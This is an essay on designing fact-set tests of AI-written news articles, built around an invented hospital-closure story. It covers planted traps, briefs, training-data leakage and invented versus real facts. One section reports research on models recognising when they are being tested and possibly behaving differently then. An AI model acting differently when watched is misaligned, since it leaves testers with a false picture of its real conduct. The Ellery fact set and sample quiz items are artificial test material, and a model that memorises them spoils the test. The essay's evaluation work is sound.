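Facts 2 and 8 disagree by 52 births, and nothing in the set explains why. This tests whether the writer notices a conflict and leaves it open. A good article attributes each figure to its source or gives no total. A poor one picks a figure without mentioning the conflict, or explains the gap by guessing that the state counts home births. A subtler mistake is to subtract the state's 462 from the hospital's 590 and report a fall of 128, which mixes two ways of counting. The hospital's own figures show a fall of 180 births in five years.

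The nurse's allegation tests how the model handles a serious charge from one unnamed person. The charge is serious because, if managers did know by the spring, they misled their staff in the August memo. Newsrooms don't leave the decision to use such a source to the writer. At the American public broadcaster NPR, only certain senior editors can approve an anonymous source, according to NPR's *Who said that?* (2025). The BBC's *Section 03 Accuracy* requires a journalist who wants to rely on a single unnamed source for a serious allegation to refer the proposal to the director of editorial policy. A model can't ask an editor, so the brief has to record that one has approved the source.

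The writer doesn't have to use her, even with approval. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources?* allows anonymous material only if it is vital to the report and is information, not opinion or speculation. A nurse who says "I can't prove it" may well fail that test, so the grading notes should accept an article that leaves her out. A writer who includes her has to keep the word "may" and tell readers as much as possible about who she is. The BBC also requires such a description, according to The Trust Project's *British Broadcasting Corporation*.

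It also has to deal with Renner's lack of reply. Marketplace's *Standards of Practice*, the rules of an American business programme, call for giving the accused ample opportunity to learn of the damaging material and time to respond. Fact 16 therefore includes dates, which show that Renner had a week. That is fair, but an email an hour before the deadline would not have been. "Renner had not replied" is accurate. "Renner declined to comment" implies a decision that the facts don't show. "The hospital denies the claim" is an invention, because neither Renner's silence nor Whitlock's refusal to discuss the timing is a denial.

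The twins in the elevator are the irrelevant but vivid detail. The anecdote has a source and a good punchline but nothing to do with the closure, so it tests whether a writer who has understood the story can leave out good material. NCTJ exams use a different kind of red herring, a false lead that tests whether the writer has understood the story. In November 2023, candidates covered an overturned lorry on a busy road, and the material included a suggestion of a charity road race. NCTJ's *National Qualification in Journalism Examiners’ Report 2023-24* (2024) records that they avoided the red herrings but tended to leave out key information that new readers needed.

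The missing fact is the year the ward opened. Fact 7 gives 1962 as the year the hospital opened, but the ward could have opened later. Reports of a closure usually mention how long the place lasted, so a writer may well use the hospital's date and announce the end of six decades of births. The twins' birth doesn't settle the question, since babies can be born in a hospital that has no maternity ward. The writer can give the hospital's age or leave out how long the ward lasted.

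Most of the fact set should be easy, because a test with a trap in every entry would mostly reward suspicion. People distort plain facts too. NCTJ found that some candidates in another 2024 exam had read a temporary suspension of work at a landfill site as permanent. In an older exam, about an airport's £32m plan for coping with snow, candidates gave the cost as £132m or £20m, according to HoldtheFrontPage, a news site about the British regional press.

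### The brief

A brief for the news version might read:

> Write a news story for the front page of the county's weekly paper, dated 22 January. Readers know the hospital but have not heard about the closure. Write no more than 250 words. Use only the facts and quotations supplied. You may do arithmetic with them. You may use general knowledge to understand the material, but not to add to it. Words inside quotation marks must match the supplied wording. The editor has approved using the unnamed nurse as a source; describe her as "a nurse-midwife at the hospital". If the story needs a fact you do not have, write around the gap or say that the information is missing. After the story, list any questions you would ask the reporter.

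The article's length should depend on the size of the fact set. Ellery's 24 facts and three quotations come to about 300 words, so the 600 words that a front page might give the story would force the writer to pad. A story that long would need a set more than twice this size. The essential and valuable facts, with the quotations, take up roughly 225 words before any attribution, so 250 words is tight enough that the writer has to make some choices. UIL's *Journalism Handbook* (2024) sets no minimum or maximum length, which is fine for students writing by hand for 45 minutes but not for a model that can produce 2,000 words in seconds.

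The brief includes the sentence about readers because the NCTJ candidates left out key information, assuming readers already knew it. That mistake is hard to mark if the brief doesn't say what readers know.

General knowledge needs a rule because nobody can write without it. NCBE's *Instructions for Taking the MPT* (2023), from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, treats what examinees have already learned as general background and has them take the specifics from the papers. Applied to Ellery, this means that a model may use its knowledge to see that a baby due on 9 March will arrive after the closure, or that Otis is a make of elevator. But it may not add that many rural hospitals have stopped delivering babies, even though that is true and most editors would welcome the context. Once the rules admit true statements from outside, a checker has to research every one of them. A setter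 who wants national context can put it in the set. (Strictly, the model may not explain the Otis joke either, which is no great loss.)

The questions at the end also come from the bar exam. Scherr's examinees have to recognise when facts are missing and suggest where to find them. A writer who asks when the ward opened, or how ambulances will reach Corrin in snow, has noticed a gap in the facts and can put the question in the list instead of the article. The tester should publish the brief with the results, since Li and colleagues found that journalists were less likely to be convinced by a score without details of the context behind it.

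### Features and the invented scene

UIL's news and feature contests both start from a fact sheet, but UIL gives feature writers an hour instead of 45 minutes and expects them to write descriptively as well. For Ellery, the two briefs would differ like this:

| | News | Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to close the ward | The ward's last weeks |
| Maximum length | 250 words | 900 words |
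| Opening | The closure, its effect or the public meeting | A person, place or moment from the reporter's notes |
| Order | Most important facts first | Any order that works, with the closure explained early |
| Description | Not needed | Expected, but only from the notes |
| Extra material | None | About 800 words of scene notes and longer interviews |
| Tier of the geese (fact 23) | Background | Valuable |

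Writers are most tempted to invent when they describe a scene, and teachers sometimes encourage it. The tips with UIL's cat story allow students "freedom to describe the scene as you think it might have existed", but also advise them to stay close to the prompt. *Feature comforts* (Boehringer, 2024) tells students not to make things up to liven up a story. But one opening it recommends, about a boy who raises money for cancer research after his mother's death, includes several quotations that aren't among the four facts listed for it. The quotations may come from a fuller fact sheet, but a checker with only those four facts would have to treat them as invented.

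If a brief demands a scene and the set doesn't contain one, the setter is partly to blame for what follows. Facts 23 and 24 are too thin to carry the opening of a 900-word feature. The feature version therefore needs notes like these:

> 14 January, 9.40 p.m. Corridor lights low. Room 4: bed stripped, wall clock stopped at ten past six. Someone has drawn glasses on one of the geese in ballpoint. Nurse at the desk eating soup from a flask. Phone rings once, a wrong number.

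A writer can do a lot with a goose in glasses and a stopped clock, but can't add details that aren't in the fact set, such as tomato soup, a nurse's sigh or the smell of disinfectant in the corridor. A night with two occupied rooms and a wrong number can reasonably be called "a quiet night", but not "total silence", because the phone rang. The same limit applies to thoughts and feelings. Marlow said that she had timed the drive, so an article can report that, but it can't say she lay awake worrying about it.

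The nurse with the soup appears in the fact set on the same date as the reporter's interview with the anonymous nurse. A writer who assumes they are the same woman has invented a link and may have exposed a source. The setter should either add this ambiguity to the list of planted difficulties or move the interview to another day.

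## Keeping the model's memory out of the test

If Ellery County were real, a model trained on news coverage of the closure could, without reading the file, write that the next ward is 38 miles away, and the checker would give it credit. The model might also add, correctly, that a state senator called the decision a disgrace.

Both are leakage, but the senator is fairly easy to catch because she isn't in the file. A remembered fact that matches the file can't be detected from the article, so the tester has to prevent this kind of leakage or measure it separately.

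### Four kinds of material

| Material | Cost | Realism | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training cutoff | Low per story, but the setter has to keep paying it | Full | Until a newer model trains on the coverage |
| Unpublished reporting | Low for the newsroom that owns it, apart from writing down everything the reporter knows | Full | Until publication, or until the notes go to an outside company's model |
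| Real material with names and numbers replaced | About two hours per document | High, if the new details fit together | Longer, but a model may recognise a distinctive story |
| Invented events | An hour or more by hand, much less with a model | Depends on the writer | Until the set appears online |

The obvious way to keep a model's memory out of the test is to use recent news, as NewsAgent's team did. A model shouldn't remember anything after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, but that date is often unclear. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about five years of news and looked for the point where their answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that point was September 2023. OpenAI had given the cutoff as July 2024, and the model said September 2021 when asked. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse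 at two points, February 2023 and December 2024, perhaps because Anthropic trained it in stages.

A model may also have information from after its stated cutoff date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied having any later information. When told that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. This could have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. Companies can also add later news by hand to the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's release. The release date is better for a newsroom because anyone can look it up.

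The tester also has to turn off web search. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the best chatbots answered about 95 per cent of questions about emerging news correctly, so choosing a story from after the model's training cutoff doesn't protect the test if the model can look the story up.

Even with search off, a model may know the background to a real story from its training data. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) used articles published months after its models' cutoffs, but couldn't rule out that earlier training data had foreshadowed some of the events. For example, a ward that closes in March may well have been short of nurses for years, and the local paper may have reported the shortage.

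A model can answer some questions about recent news from this kind of background. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) asked models 200 questions about events from November and December 2025. Without internet access or answer options, the models got between 3.5 and 21.5 per cent right, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest. Some of the correct answers came from reasoning. For example, many leading models named the CIA as the American agency that had attacked a Venezuelan dock, which they could infer from its long history of covert operations abroad.

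The biggest problem with testing on recent news is that later models may have trained on it. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes from June 2022 to September 2024 without giving it any articles. The model did better on the older quizzes, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, several months before its reported cutoff of December 2023. The later quizzes may also have been harder, as the team acknowledges, but memory is the likelier explanation. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with FreshQA, a fixed set of questions meant to test knowledge of current facts. GPT-5.2 answered 72.2 per cent of them correctly without the internet.

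An old test gives newer models an advantage. If a 2026 model beats a 2024 model on a story from 2025, it may write better or it may have seen the story in training. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace their questions every quarter, at an estimated $700 per release, which is cheap because a model writes them. But spring and autumn scores then come from different questions, so it's hard to tell whether models have improved.

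Unpublished reporting avoids the cutoff problem and is as realistic as material can be. But the newsroom can use it only until publication, and perhaps only once, because the first test may leak it. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, treated their own unpublished documents as potentially leaked after sending them to outside companies' models. A newsroom with a contract that forbids training on its data can worry less about such leaks, though it still has to protect people like the nurse-midwife.

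Replacing the names in a real story keeps its structure, but it is slow work. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 Wikipedia introductions. An AI agent drafted the annotations and 15 people corrected them, which took about 200 hours in all. The new details also needed rules to keep them consistent, so that parts added up to their totals and dates stayed in order. Changing only some of the details is risky. The three models the paper reports in most detail became less accurate as the share of replaced names and numbers rose to about half, then partly recovered as it approached 100 per cent. A partly changed text puts familiar people in unfamiliar situations, so the model's memory conflicts with the text.

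A model can't remember coverage of invented events. Monteiro and colleagues hired a company whose writers in India produced 17,954 fictional documents of about 1,000 words each, some of them news articles. Writing each document and its questions took an hour to an hour and a half, not counting research. Models did poorly on the questions when they weren't given the documents. On TriviaQA, an older test based on real facts, withholding the documents made little difference, so models could answer from memory.

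Even invented facts can end up in a model's training data once they are published. Monteiro and colleagues released their documents in five batches to delay this, but the last was due in June 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen them all.

### How NeoQA invents its news

Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write almost everything in NeoQA, a set of fictional news stories with questions about them. It contains 15 timelines, each a chain of ten events. They built each one like this:

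1. GPT-4o listed 20 kinds of news, 20 types of event for each kind, and ten one-sentence summaries for each type. The team drew 15 of these summaries at random to start the timelines.
2. GPT-4o expanded the summary into ten sentences, then added up to two details to each. This gave 20 to 30 facts per event, each a single sentence. It then corrected any that contradicted earlier events.
3. The program looked up every new person, place and organisation in Wikipedia. If it found a match, GPT-4o had to invent another name. The program also kept a record of each invented entity, so that a food blogger in the first event would have the same job and birthday in the tenth.
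4. GPT-4o suggested several directions for the next event, and the program picked one at random. GPT-4o then wrote three versions of it that couldn't all happen, and the program drew one of those. The process returned to step 2 until the timeline had ten events.

The draw in step 4 is needed because GPT-4o could have retold a real scandal with the names changed. In one timeline, a dessert restaurant called Amber Glaze Delights faces accusations about its suppliers. In one possible next event, the restaurant suspended business for an internal audit, but the program drew a different event. The draw pushes the plot away from events GPT-4o might have memorized, but the plot can still resemble GPT-4o's writing because GPT-4o wrote all the options.

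The Wikipedia check can also miss real names, because a small hospital or a local councillor may not have a page. Tighidet and colleagues searched the web as well, and a setter should do the same. Otherwise, the test article could accuse a real person named Paul Renner of ignoring the press.

GPT-4o then wrote 1,800 news articles, each based on a selection of facts about one event, and accompanying multiple-choice questions. "Multi-hop" questions require the reader to combine two facts about the same person or thing. "Time-span" questions ask how much time passed between two points in the story.

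To check quality, the team had GPT-4o answer its own questions using only the facts it had chosen as evidence. They dropped the questions it got wrong, along with time-span questions that gave away part of their own answer, which removed 1,122 of 2,639 questions (42.5 per cent). A second model then checked the articles against the facts. It found 98.1 per cent of the facts that were meant to be present, and confirmed the absence of 92.2 per cent of those that were meant to be missing. Three people also judged each of 350 examples, and the majority agreed with the answer key 94 per cent of the time. Individual annotators agreed with one another only moderately, which suggests that the questions are hard for people too.

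Nobody checked whether the articles read like real news, and the team warns that the timelines may still contain contradictions. Anyone using the method for a writing test would have to check both. Discarding two questions in five is a nuisance when a model writes them, but having an editor throw out fact sets at that rate would be a serious expense.

### Why models can guess invented facts

NeoQA's most important result for a test setter is that a model can beat chance on some questions about invented events without seeing any evidence, which is a weakness in NeoQA's own method. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a random sample of the questions, with four options each and no evidence. It scored 24.4 per cent on time-span questions, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance, but 53.6 per cent on multi-hop questions.

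The team looked through the correct answers and found no obvious giveaways. One question asks for the name of an installation by an artist who had adapted her work to new rules on sustainable materials. The correct answer is "Rebirth in Motion", which perhaps suits recycled materials, and the other options are "Echoes of Harmony", "Resonance of Memories" and "Industrial Bloom". Another question asks how much voter turnout rose in a pilot scheme, and it's hard to see a reason to prefer 35 per cent to 28.

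Their explanation is that the writer and the guesser are too alike. Language models write by choosing likely words, and models trained on similar text assign similar probabilities to words. When GPT-4o makes up a fact, it therefore tends to choose one that another model would also rate as likely.

An earlier experiment, *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), supports this. Thirteen models wrote four-option questions about made-up concepts and then answered one another's, getting 54 per cent right on average. When a model first wrote a paragraph about its concept and then based a question on it, the others got 86 per cent right without seeing the paragraph. This is uncomfortably close to having a model write a fact set and then the questions about it.

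Some of this success comes from the wrong options. In the paragraph-based questions, most models made the correct option the longest of the four more than half the time. So 53.6 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-4 Turbo could have produced half of NeoQA's facts unprompted. But length explains only part of the result, and people can't easily spot whatever explains the rest. When the researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves, they did much worse than the models. An editor who finds a model-written fact set unpredictable may therefore be wrong.

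NeoQA's time-span questions suggest a remedy. Their answers depend on two dates, and a model can't work out from a plausible plot whether a forum took place nine or 16 days after its announcement. A setter can get the same effect by drawing details at random from a sensible range. For Ellery, the setter could draw the distance to Corrin from 25 to 60 miles and the board's vote from the possible majorities. The setter then knows the chance of a lucky guess in advance, but still has to check that the details fit together, so that Marlow's 50-minute drive remains possible.

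Using human writers helps too. Models scored poorly on questions about Monteiro and colleagues' documents when they couldn't read them. But people also invent likely things. One of those documents describes an attack on "Greenfield University", and the matching question is which incident drew attention to cybersecurity breaches in education. The answer is a ransomware attack, which many people would have guessed. Any realistic story is partly predictable, and so are real ones, as the question about the CIA shows. The sensible approach is to have a person write the plot and to choose the numbers, dates and names at random.

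Guessable facts matter less in an article test than in a quiz, because the writer has the file and usually has no reason to guess. But they do matter when the writer reads carelessly. If the file gives the most predictable reason for a closure, a model that skipped that entry may still get the reason right. The setter should therefore make some of the essential facts a little surprising.

GPT-4 Turbo and the seven open models that Glockner and colleagues tested in full date from 2024 and are now old. Zhang and colleagues' results are more recent. On their questions, GPT-5.2 scored 21.5 per cent and the older GPT-4.1 scored 14 per cent. The gap could reflect better guessing or more recent training data, and either is a reason to rerun the test on each new model. NeoQA may also have leaked by now. The team encrypted the dataset, but the paper prints the whole first event of the Amber Glaze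 Delights timeline in plain text.

### Withholding the file

A tester can check any fact set for leakage by withholding the facts from the model, asking for them anyway and comparing the success rate with chance. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this for tests of web search by taking away the models' search tools. A correct answer then shows that the model didn't need to look the fact up, though, as the paper points out, it doesn't prove that the model memorised it.

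The tester should begin with open questions, such as "How many babies did Ellery County Hospital deliver last year?", and tell the model to guess if it doesn't know. Otherwise a refusal could hide what the model remembers, as with GPT-4o and the Biden meeting. The model would be unlikely to guess the exact figure, 410, by luck.

Multiple-choice questions should follow in a new conversation, because open questions alone would miss facts that a model can recognise but can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on made-up facts and found that they learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same gap on real facts such as old basketball scores.

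The wrong options should be about as long as the right one, come from the same random draw where possible, and be shuffled together with it. Zhou and colleagues found that models generally did better when the options stayed in their original order.

For Ellery, the setter might write 20 questions with four options each. Twelve ask about arbitrary details and eight about the plot. Here are five of them:

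| Question | Options | Type |
|---|---|---|
| How far away is the next nearest maternity ward? | 29, 38, 44 or 53 miles | Arbitrary |
| How did the board vote? | 4 to 3, 5 to 2, 6 to 1 or 7 to 0 | Arbitrary |
| How many women are due to give birth at Ellery after the closure? | 68, 81, 97 or 115 | Arbitrary |
| What reason did the chief executive give? | Falling births, financial losses, too few night staff or an unsafe building | Plot |
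| What did the August memo tell staff about the ward? | It would close, move, stay open or merge with Corrin's | Plot |

If a model gets nine of 20 questions right when guessing would average five, the result could be a sign of leakage, since blind guessing does that well only about 4 per cent of the time. It could also mean that the plot is predictable, which can be checked by scoring the plot questions separately. Suppose the model gets three of the 12 questions about arbitrary details right, the same as guessing would average, but six of the eight about the plot, where guessing would average two. Its extra correct answers then come from how hospital closures usually go, not from any memory of this one. The same pattern appears in NeoQA, and the fix is to make the plot less predictable or write better wrong options.

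Now suppose the file describes an actual closure and the model gets nine of the 12 arbitrary details right. Blind guessing would produce that score about four times in 10,000, and a model couldn't work out from general knowledge of hospitals that the number of expectant mothers is 97. The model has almost certainly seen the story, so the tester should drop the set for that model.

A single fact set will reveal only heavy leakage. A model that remembers two of the 12 details and guesses the rest will average 4.5 correct answers, which is too close to the three expected by chance to tell the difference. Over 30 such sets, it would get about 135 of 360 questions right instead of the 90 expected by chance, and a gap that large almost never comes from luck. The tester should therefore add up the results across all the sets before deciding that they are clean. Since the multiple-choice questions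 reveal the answers, it's also wise to run them only after the model has written its articles, at least if the model's owner might train on what users send.

An AI claim checker needs the same test. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models could judge claims better than chance without being given any evidence. If the closure is real and the senator's remark was in the checker's training data, the checker may mark that sentence as supported based on its training rather than the supplied facts.

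## Can invented facts stand in for real ones?

An invented story removes most of the leakage, because a hospital that never existed can't be in a model's training data. It also lacks nearly everything that residents of a real town know about their hospital. Whether invented facts are a good substitute depends on the purpose of the test and on whether models write differently about places that aren't in their training data.

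### What a setter gains by inventing

The main advantage of invented facts is control. The setter of the Ellery set can make the hospital and the state register disagree by 52 births with no explanation anywhere in the file, which nobody could arrange with real institutions. The setter can also change one fact and see how the article changes, which is impossible with a real event because it happened only one way. For example, the setter can test whether the midwife's allegation moves up the story if she agrees to give her name, or whether the board's vote moves up if it is 4 to 3.

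Invented sets also make checking quicker. If an article about a real closure mentions a fine that the hospital paid in 2019, the checker has to find out whether the fine is outside knowledge or an invention, which may take an hour. Ellery County Hospital has no history beyond its file, so the fine is an invention and the checker can move on. (A general statement about rural hospitals would still need the research.)

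Testing models for distortion will produce some distorted articles, and if the story is real, these will contain false statements about real people. A tester who published examples of bad articles might repeat a false claim that a real hospital's managers lied to their staff. False statements about an invented person, such as Paul Renner, harm nobody, provided the tester first searched for the name to check that it didn't belong to a real person.

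Renamed and invented sets are also easier to replace. Tighidet and colleagues used one set of rules per document to make ten versions of each of their 100 renamed documents, with different names and numbers in each version. If a version leaks, the tester can make another.

### What a real story brings with it

A real hospital closure has a history. The hospital may have nearly gone bankrupt six years ago, and voters may have approved a tax to save it. The board may have voted unanimously for a decade, so that a 5 to 2 vote amounts to a revolt. A reporter who has covered the board might lead with the split without being told why it matters. The Ellery file gives the same vote count but none of the history that would make it significant.

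The setter could add that this was the board's first split vote in ten years, but doing so would also tell the writer that the vote is important. Part of news judgement is noticing the odd fact without a hint, so the more background the setter supplies, the less of that judgement the set tests.

Reputation and legal risk are even harder to invent. A real board chair could sue over a sentence implying that he had helped to deceive the staff, so a careful editor would have a lawyer read it first. Renner is invented, so there is no such risk. A model might write more cautiously about a real person who appears in its training data, or less cautiously if that data includes accusations against them, and a test using invented facts can't detect either tendency. The Ellery brief also has to state what readers already know about the hospital, which a writer for a real paper would have to judge.

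How much this matters depends on the kind of journalism. A model probably knows very little about the board of a real county hospital, so writing about an invented county is close to the work it would do for a small local paper. A story about a president or a famous company is different, because judging what counts as news depends heavily on knowing the subject. Expertise is also hardest to separate from leakage in these stories, because a model that leads with the right fact may understand why it is unusual or may have learned which fact the newspapers led with.

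### The same documents under different names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured how much familiar names help a model. They built two collections of more than 6,000 encyclopedia-style documents each. The collections match sentence for sentence, except that one has real names and dates and the other has made-up ones. For example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and Toronto becomes Metrovale.

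The facts came from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as links between things, such as a person and a birthplace. The team took a connected portion of it and disguised it under these rules:

- A new name has to suit the kind of thing it names. The Nile River can become the Lora River but not the Lora Pavilion.
- Related names change together. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, then George Vancouver, who gave the city its name, becomes Altheon Metronis.
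- A new name must not hint at the old one. Torioka is a bad replacement for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese.
- All dates move by the same 39 years, so parents are still born before their children.
- Measurements such as heights and populations stay out, since a mountain 8,848 metres high is obviously Everest.

Careless renaming produces nonsense. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset of altered passages, replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar" throughout one text and so created the Amritsar White Sox. Renaming can also cause problems in a hospital story. If the twins in the elevator were real and the test setter renamed Otis as Martin, the anecdote would lose its joke about the elevator brand, and the renamed set of facts would tempt writers less than the real one.

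Gu and colleagues had a model write every document with the made-up names, then put the real names back. A model writing about Austria is liable to add details about Vienna from memory, but it has no memorized details to add about a country with a made-up name. The team then told a model that the names were false, asked it to guess the real subject of each disguised document, and discarded the documents whose subjects it identified. This check cost about half of the $372 they spent on models. Anyone renaming a real news story could copy both steps.

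### The knowledge advantage gap

The team wrote 1,200 multi-hop questions in both versions. One asks who gave his name to the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born. The answer is George Vancouver. In the disguised version the actor is Derek Veylan and the answer is Altheon Metronis. The "knowledge advantage gap" is a subtraction:

gap = score with real names − score with made-up names

The score, from 0 to 100, measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. These are the results for four models:

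| Model | No documents: real names | No documents: made-up names | Gap | Documents supplied: real names | Documents supplied: made-up names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 | 1.6 | 15.5 | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 73.6 | 82.8 | −9.2 |

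Without documents, the models scored about 20 on the real names and almost nothing on the made-up ones, so a gap of about 20 points comes from memory. When each model received ten documents, two to four of which were needed for the answer, the models did as well or better with the made-up names. GPT-5-mini's two-point difference could be chance, but the other three models' differences are too large for that.

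Gu and colleagues think that memory distracted the models from the text in front of them, which is plausible, though the scores don't prove it. The scoring may also have contributed. Real places and institutions often have several names, and a model loses marks for giving a correct name in a different form, while Altheon Metronis appears under only one name.

The result also depends on giving the model everything it needs. When the models had to search the collection, a single search found 56 per cent of the needed documents under real names and 45 per cent under made-up ones, and results stayed 20 to 25 points higher with real names. A writing test that requires searching a large archive could put invented stories at a disadvantage. The Ellery writer has the whole file, so the last three columns of the table are the better guide.

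If articles follow the same pattern, tests with invented facts will miss errors that a model's memory causes on real stories. A model has no remembered birth total or senator's remark to add to the Ellery story, so a tester who used only invented sets would report fewer errors than a newsroom would see.

Another SynthWorlds task shows that models draw on memory even when they have the text. The model had to get from one page to another by clicking links. With real names and the full text of each page, in 35 per cent of its steps GPT-5-mini's reasoning mentioned something it hadn't seen on any page. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figure was 15 per cent. One model reasoned, for instance, that Ghent is in Belgium and so probably links to pages about Brussels. Relying on memory is sensible when looking for a route, but a writer working from a fact set shouldn't do it.

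### A study that found the opposite

Tighidet and colleagues also supplied the documents, but all nine of their models did worse on the renamed versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The accuracy of the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent, so its error rate rose from 4.3 to 7.7 per cent. Even when a question only asked for a name or number stated in the document, accuracy fell by 2 to 9 points. Familiar names seem to have helped the models read the documents.

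Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. With made-up names, the two models scored 9 or 10 points better in SynthWorlds and about 3 points worse in Tighidet and colleagues' study, so the difference probably comes from the tests, not the models. One possible cause is that Tighidet and colleagues told the models to use only the document, while Gu and colleagues didn't. A model given that instruction may still benefit from familiar names while relying less on memory. The scoring also differed, because Tighidet and colleagues accepted any answer with the same meaning as the correct one. The Ellery brief forbids outside facts too, so Tighidet and colleagues' study is the closer guide in that respect.

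They also checked the wrong answers for direct signs that the models were answering from memory. When a model got a renamed question wrong, it gave the original real-world answer only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. The rate was about as low when they kept the famous names and changed just the numbers and dates, but that rate is understated because they counted every question without a wrong answer as zero.

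Both studies tested question answering, not article writing. A question specifies which fact to find and leaves room for one short answer, while an article contains dozens of claims chosen by the writer. Errors from memory would most likely appear as unrequested background, which has little place in a short answer. Memory could therefore cause more errors in articles than either study suggests. It could also cause fewer, because a writer can leave out anything confusing.

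Taking memory away doesn't stop a model from inventing things, either. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, completed sentences about the heights of mountains. It gave the correct height for Mount Cook, 3,724 metres, and was nearly as confident in giving about 2,800 metres for Mount Silverhorn, which doesn't exist. A model could invent an opening year for the Ellery ward in the same way.

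### Models that recognise a test

Invented facts might also let the model recognize that it is being tested. A county that isn't on any map, two birth totals that don't match and a brief full of prohibitions strongly suggest a test.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal activity differs between tests and real use, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a difference in all six models it examined. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of chats and longer tasks, 413 of them from tests, and asked them which were from tests. Given one record from a test and one from real use, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of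 three leading companies did better than that company's older ones, so the problem is probably growing.

It's less clear how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. EvalDetectBench measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. Its paper cites experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to this recognition and changed how models behaved in safety tests, but safety tests are very different from news writing. A model that recognises a test might check its quotations more carefully than usual, and the newsroom would then see more errors than the tester did.

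Real facts wouldn't entirely stop an AI from recognising the test, because a numbered list with a word limit looks like an exam whether or not the hospital exists. Testers can do more by sending the file in the same format and through the same software that the newsroom uses for reporters' notes. Each set of facts should also get a new conversation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) put each of its AI characters through a series of scenarios in one long conversation, and the characters showed more signs of recognising the test as it went on. One remarked on the "lightning round" of scenarios. Each character saw each item only once, so this is more an illustration than a finding, but separate conversations are an easy precaution.

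The tester can also ask each model afterwards, in a separate conversation, whether the file came from a test or a newsroom. If models answer "test" more often for invented facts than for real ones, that would be a reason against using invented facts.

### False facts and strange ones

A model may also treat a premise differently if it can tell the premise is untrue. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models to accept any statement placed in a marked part of the prompt. Their results for their main model, Qwen3-8B, before this training are more useful to a test setter than those after it. Given a false fact, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, the untrained model sometimes accepted it, but then almost always said the information came from the prompt. When the user objected twice, it stuck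 to the false fact in fewer than 1 per cent of conversations. The researchers also searched its internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong", which were common just after a false fact and almost absent after a true one.

The untrained model could also tell invented names from real ones. It gave invented things, such as the Ondari River and the Merrowgate Library, an average probability of being real of under 1 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for real things of the same kind. The county's name, Ellery, is more ordinary, but test setters should assume that a large model may detect that the county doesn't exist.

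Still, the closure of an invented ward contradicts nothing the model knows, unlike the claim that New York is in the Himalayas. The closest examples in the paper are made-up events dated after the model's training, and even the trained models tended to attribute these to the prompt. In an article, that habit might appear as extra attribution, such as "according to the press release", and make a model look more careful on invented stories than on real ones. This is a guess, since Sutradhar and Roger didn't test news writing and most of their models were small.

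A model that accepts a premise can still add made-up details to it. When a trained model was told that Tom Hanks had retired from acting to concentrate on his pottery business in Maine, it added names for the business and its town.

Invented facts may confuse a model more by being unfamiliar than by being false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, showed 21 open models 100 made-up statements and then asked whether various true statements were correct. After reading 100 statements with nonsense names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," the typical model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before. After statements from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, it stopped accepting about a quarter. The effect on an article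 would probably be much smaller, because the models had to choose among three fixed answers and 100 disconnected claims are very different from a reporter's file. But the result is a good reason to give an invented county ordinary names and events.

### A three-way study

The way to settle the matter is to compare articles written from real, renamed and invented fact sets. The study could run like this:

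1. Choose real stories, some obscure and some heavily covered, and write a complete fact set for each.
2. Rename each one by rules like those in SynthWorlds, changing the numbers as well but keeping their relations, so that a fall in births is still a fall of about the same size. Ask a separate model to identify the real story, and redo any set that it recognises.
3. Write an invented story to match each real one, with the same type of event and the same number of quotations, planted difficulties and facts in each tier. A person should write the plot, since NeoQA's model-written ones proved partly guessable.
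4. Give every set to several systems with the same brief, in a new conversation each time and more than once, since a model's articles vary. Have journalists write some too, but never both versions of one story.
5. Replace the names and numbers in the articles about real events with those from the renamed sets, shuffle all the articles and remove any sign of who wrote them.
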